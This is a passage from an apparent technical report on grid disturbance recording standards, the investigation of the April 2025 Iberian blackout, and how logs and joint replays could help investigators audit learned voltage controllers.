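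The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory recording rules. Its standard PRC-002-5, reproduced in *Normes de fiabilité et leur annexe Québec* (Coordonnateur de la fiabilité, 2026), covers selected parts of the main network and large conventional generators. Another NERC standard, PRC-028-1 (*Disturbance Monitoring and Reporting Requirements for Inverter-Based Resources*), covers solar farms, wind farms and other plants that connect through power electronics.

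| Requirement | PRC-002-5 | PRC-028-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fault waveform | 16 samples per cycle | 64 samples per cycle |
| Usual minimum length | 30 cycles (0.5 seconds) | 2 seconds |
| Voltage triggers | Undervoltage, or overcurrent instead | Overvoltage and undervoltage |
| Dynamic recording | 30 values a second | 60 values a second |
| Largest clock error | 2 ms | 1 ms, but 100 ms for inverter units |
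| Data retrievable for | 10 days | 20 days |

NERC wrote the second standard after several disturbances involving solar plants, including those linked to the Blue Cut and Canyon 2 fires in California. According to NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard PRC-028-1* (2024), reports on these events recommended recorders at wind and solar plants. The standard took effect on 1 April 2025, but Ianni's *PRC-028 & PRC-029 IPs and Data Submittals* explains that an owner of existing plants on the main grid has until the end of 2028 to bring half of them into compliance and until 1 January 2030 for the rest.

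The standard requires new inverters to save their fault codes and alarms when they trip, and older inverters to do so if they can. These records show which protective function acted, but not what the inverter's controller had computed beforehand. The standard doesn't cover plants below 20 MVA (roughly 20 megawatts), so it excludes all rooftop solar.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal is a good test of how much investigators can reconstruct from such records. None of the causes they identified involved a learned controller.

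ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the investigation. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, set up an expert panel on 12 May 2025. Experts from unaffected grid operators in Austria and Hungary led the panel, which also included members from the affected operators. It published a factual report in October 2025 and a final report in March 2026. As in aviation investigations, the panel did not assign liability.

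Earlier that day, power and voltage on the grid had oscillated during two separate periods. Operators damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. The table combines times from Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025), an account of the factual report, with figures from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), an account of the final report.

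| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises. Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and smaller ones by 208 MW. Net demand on local networks rises by about 317 MW. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16.460 and 12:33:16.820 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18.020 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
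| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:20.473 | The link to Morocco trips |
| 12:33:21.535 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:23.960 | The last link to France trips and the system collapses |

The panel attributed the collapse to many interacting factors, most of which concerned reactive power. Reactive power flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Absorbing it lowers the voltage, and supplying it raises the voltage. Spanish renewable plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. If a group of plants absorbs 20 units for every 100 MW it generates, cutting its output by 500 MW removes 100 units of absorption and raises the voltage. Each plant that disconnected also raised the voltage, which led to more disconnections.

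Several safeguards failed to stop this. Some conventional generators absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, and protection settings disconnected some plants too early. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) adds that Spain's shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, had only about 58% of their capacity connected at 12:32. Operators had to switch the reactors by hand and ran out of time.

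The panel also ran counterfactual simulations, which showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that more inertia (from heavy spinning machines that resist changes in frequency) would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of the European grid. The second result rules out a remedy that might have seemed obvious.

#### Missing and badly timed data

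The panel needed data from distribution companies and generators as well as from the grid operators, and had trouble getting it in Spain. A month after the blackout, ENTSO-E asked the Spanish government for help because these companies were reluctant to share data, citing confidentiality (*Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout*, 2025). Lusa (2025), the Portuguese news agency, reported that the collection took five months and about 150 formal requests. A panel leader said that some data, mainly from small units such as domestic solar panels, didn't exist.

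Larger plants also had gaps in their records. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's statement that it could not identify why some generators had tripped before the blackout, because their owners said they had no fault recordings. The panel also warned that the exact order of many events was hard to determine, because they happened close together and clocks were poorly synchronised. Some trips may be missing from its timeline.

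This weakens the account of individual plants more than that of the cascade. Reactive power affects voltage in a well-understood way, and the recorded voltages rose as plants disconnected. But investigators can't tell an owner to correct a protection setting if they don't know which protection acted.

Even precise measurements could mislead. Overvoltage protection on the 220 kV side tripped the Granada transformer while the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, within the normal range. An investigator with only the 400 kV reading might have called the trip a malfunction. At the first Badajoz substation, the reading at the time of the trip was 435.4 kV. A voltage that high could point to the cause, but the panel noted that the reading might already include the effect of the trip, since a PMU calculates each value from a short stretch of waveform.

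Official thresholds can also miss the cause of an accident. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)*, a blog post from March 2026 that reproduces part of the final report, shows that Spain's voltage exceeded 110% of its nominal value for 16 seconds. The European incident scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so it registered none in Spain, even though high voltage caused the blackout. A recorder triggered by the same threshold would not have started saving data in time.

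EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) identifies another gap: the reports had not documented which decision-support tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed. EPRI, an American research institute, counted more than 100 manual switching actions that morning that affected voltage control. The power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for the review and have an interest in drawing attention to the grid operator, but the point is a good one, because if an operator acts on a tool's advice, the breaker record shows only the action.

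### A log for a learned voltage controller

Suppose a learned controller at a substation adjusts reactive power ten times a second. Its log would need the following records, with invented examples:

| Record | Example | What investigators could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements as received | 418.2 kV, marked valid | Whether the controller had the right voltage |
| Age of each measurement | 180 ms | Whether it could have known about a recent trip |
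| Proposed action | Absorb 40 more units | What the network chose |
| Constraint checks | Cut to 25 by the ramp limit | Whether a written rule changed the choice |
| Executed action | 25 units, confirmed after 60 ms | Whether the equipment obeyed |
| Operator overrides | Held at 10 units, with time and user | Whose instruction took effect |
| Model version and state | Hash and a regular snapshot of memory | Which computation to rerun |
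| Clock status | Last synchronised 4 seconds ago | How far to trust the timestamps |

The log has to record the proposed and executed actions separately. If it contained only the 25 units that were executed, investigators might retrain the network to respond more strongly, even though the ramp limit had restricted its response.

Storage is cheap compared with a car's. With 200 measurements per decision and 24 bytes for each value and its two timestamps, the measurements take up

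200 × 24 × 10 × 86,400 ≈ 4.1 billion bytes a day

or 4.1 gigabytes. The ten cameras in the robotaxi example produce that much in about 13 seconds. The owner could therefore record continuously, without relying on triggers, and keep a year of data in 1.5 terabytes. (The general requirements for replay are under "Choosing what to log and how long to keep it".)

A long retention period would help. The Iberian panel began work 14 days after the blackout. Under PRC-002-5's ten-day limit, owners could already have discarded their data by then unless somebody had asked for it sooner. The recorder would also need its own battery, because parts of Spain had no power for up to 16 hours.

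### When clocks disagree

A small clock error can make a cause look like a response. In an invented example, a controller absorbs less reactive power, the voltage rises, and a relay disconnects a solar farm 60 milliseconds after the controller's change. The relay's clock is correct but the controller's is 100 milliseconds fast, so the logs place the disconnection 40 milliseconds before the change that caused it.

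| Event | True time | Logged time |
|---|---|---|
| Controller reduces absorption | 10.000 s | 10.100 s |
| Relay trips | 10.060 s | 10.060 s |

In the combined log, the controller acts 40 milliseconds after the trip. Investigators might conclude that it responded badly to a disturbance, when it may have caused the disturbance.

They can be sure of the order of two events only if

|t₁ − t₂| > e₁ + e₂

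where t₁ and t₂ are the logged times and e₁ and e₂ are the largest possible clock errors. For a relay accurate to 1 millisecond and an inverter accurate to 100, the logged times have to differ by more than 101 milliseconds. PRC-028-1 allows exactly this combination. Patel (2024), in *Disturbance Monitoring Requirements in IEEE 2800-2022 and NERC Reliability Std PRC-028*, notes that the engineering standard IEEE 2800 is a thousand times stricter, at 1 microsecond for plant-level recorders and 100 microseconds for inverter units. NERC chose looser limits for inverters partly because it is hard to distribute a clock signal within a plant.

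Investigators can work around a clock error if the log contains measurements, not just a fault code and a timestamp. If the trip caused a sudden step in voltage, they can look for that step in the readings the controller had received when it acted. If the step isn't there, the controller was not responding to the trip. If both devices recorded the step, investigators can also use it to align the two recordings and correct the 100-millisecond error.

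### Replaying several controllers together

Once the order is clear, investigators can test causes by rerunning the controllers with a model of the grid:

1. They load a snapshot of the grid from just before the event, including its lines, generators and power flows.
2. They start each controller's archived software from its saved state.
3. The grid model calculates the voltages, and each controller receives them after its recorded delay.
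4. The model applies the controllers' actions and the protection settings, then moves to the next step.
5. Investigators compare the simulated voltages with the PMU recordings, and change something only if the two match.

Rerunning one controller at a time is easier but can miss a loop between them. Suppose two identical controllers hold the voltage at a target. Let xₜ be the deviation from the target at step t. Each controller overcorrects slightly, moving the voltage by −1.2xₜ. With one controller,

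xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 1.2xₜ = −0.2xₜ

so a disturbance soon dies out. With both,

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 2.4xₜ = −1.4xₜ

and the voltage swings further each time. The table starts with a deviation of 1 kV and compares two ways of testing what would have happened without controller A.

| Step | Both running | A removed, B's recorded actions replayed | A removed, B free to react |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
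| 1 | −1.40 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 1.48 | 0.04 |
| 3 | −2.74 | −0.87 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 3.84 | 2.42 | 0.00 |
| 5 | −5.38 | −2.19 | 0.00 |

If investigators feed either controller its recorded inputs, its outputs match the log and its design, so they find no fault. If they remove A but replay B's recorded actions, the oscillation still grows, so A seems not to have been necessary. Removing B and replaying A's recorded actions makes B seem unnecessary too. Only the last column shows that removing either controller would have stopped the oscillation.

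The Iberian cascade involved a loop of much simpler devices, in which trips raised the voltage and the higher voltage caused more trips. Testing one overvoltage relay could confirm that it tripped at its set voltage, but not that earlier trips elsewhere had pushed the voltage that high. According to Power Magazine, the panel traced one of the earlier oscillations to unstable behaviour of power converters in southern Spain, so control loops can cause problems even without any learning.

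A joint replay needs software from several companies that may not want to share it. In ENTSO-E's *Public Consultation Feedback Report* (2026), a consultant asks for a secure way to give expert committees access to fault recordings and converter responses. Responding to a different comment about comparing research on a common basis, ENTSO-E points to its plans for standard models and simulation interfaces. With a standard interface, a company could supply a sealed program that accepts measurements and returns actions. This would be enough to run a joint replay, but not to find out why a neural network produced an action. The Iberian panel also recommended a permanent framework for sharing data and a procedure for saving a snapshot of the grid model immediately after a major event.

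Demand is harder to reconstruct because nobody records most of it. In its factual report, the panel could not tell whether the 317 MW rise in net demand came from rooftop solar disconnecting, from people using more power, or from both. Data from two inverter manufacturers later showed that rooftop systems had tripped as the voltage rose. The number that tripped still matters for a replay, because disconnected panels and newly switched-on appliances respond differently to the next rise in voltage. Investigators would have to run the replay with several mixtures of the two and report whether the conclusion changed.

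The grid model is also least reliable in the conditions that matter most. Engineers can check it against data from thousands of ordinary days, but Europe had never had a blackout from cascading overvoltage before this one. A learned controller would probably have seen few such voltages in training either. A replay might therefore reproduce the controller's decisions exactly and still get the grid's response to them wrong. Investigators can check the model of those last seconds against PMU recordings of the collapse, but the recordings cover only one event.
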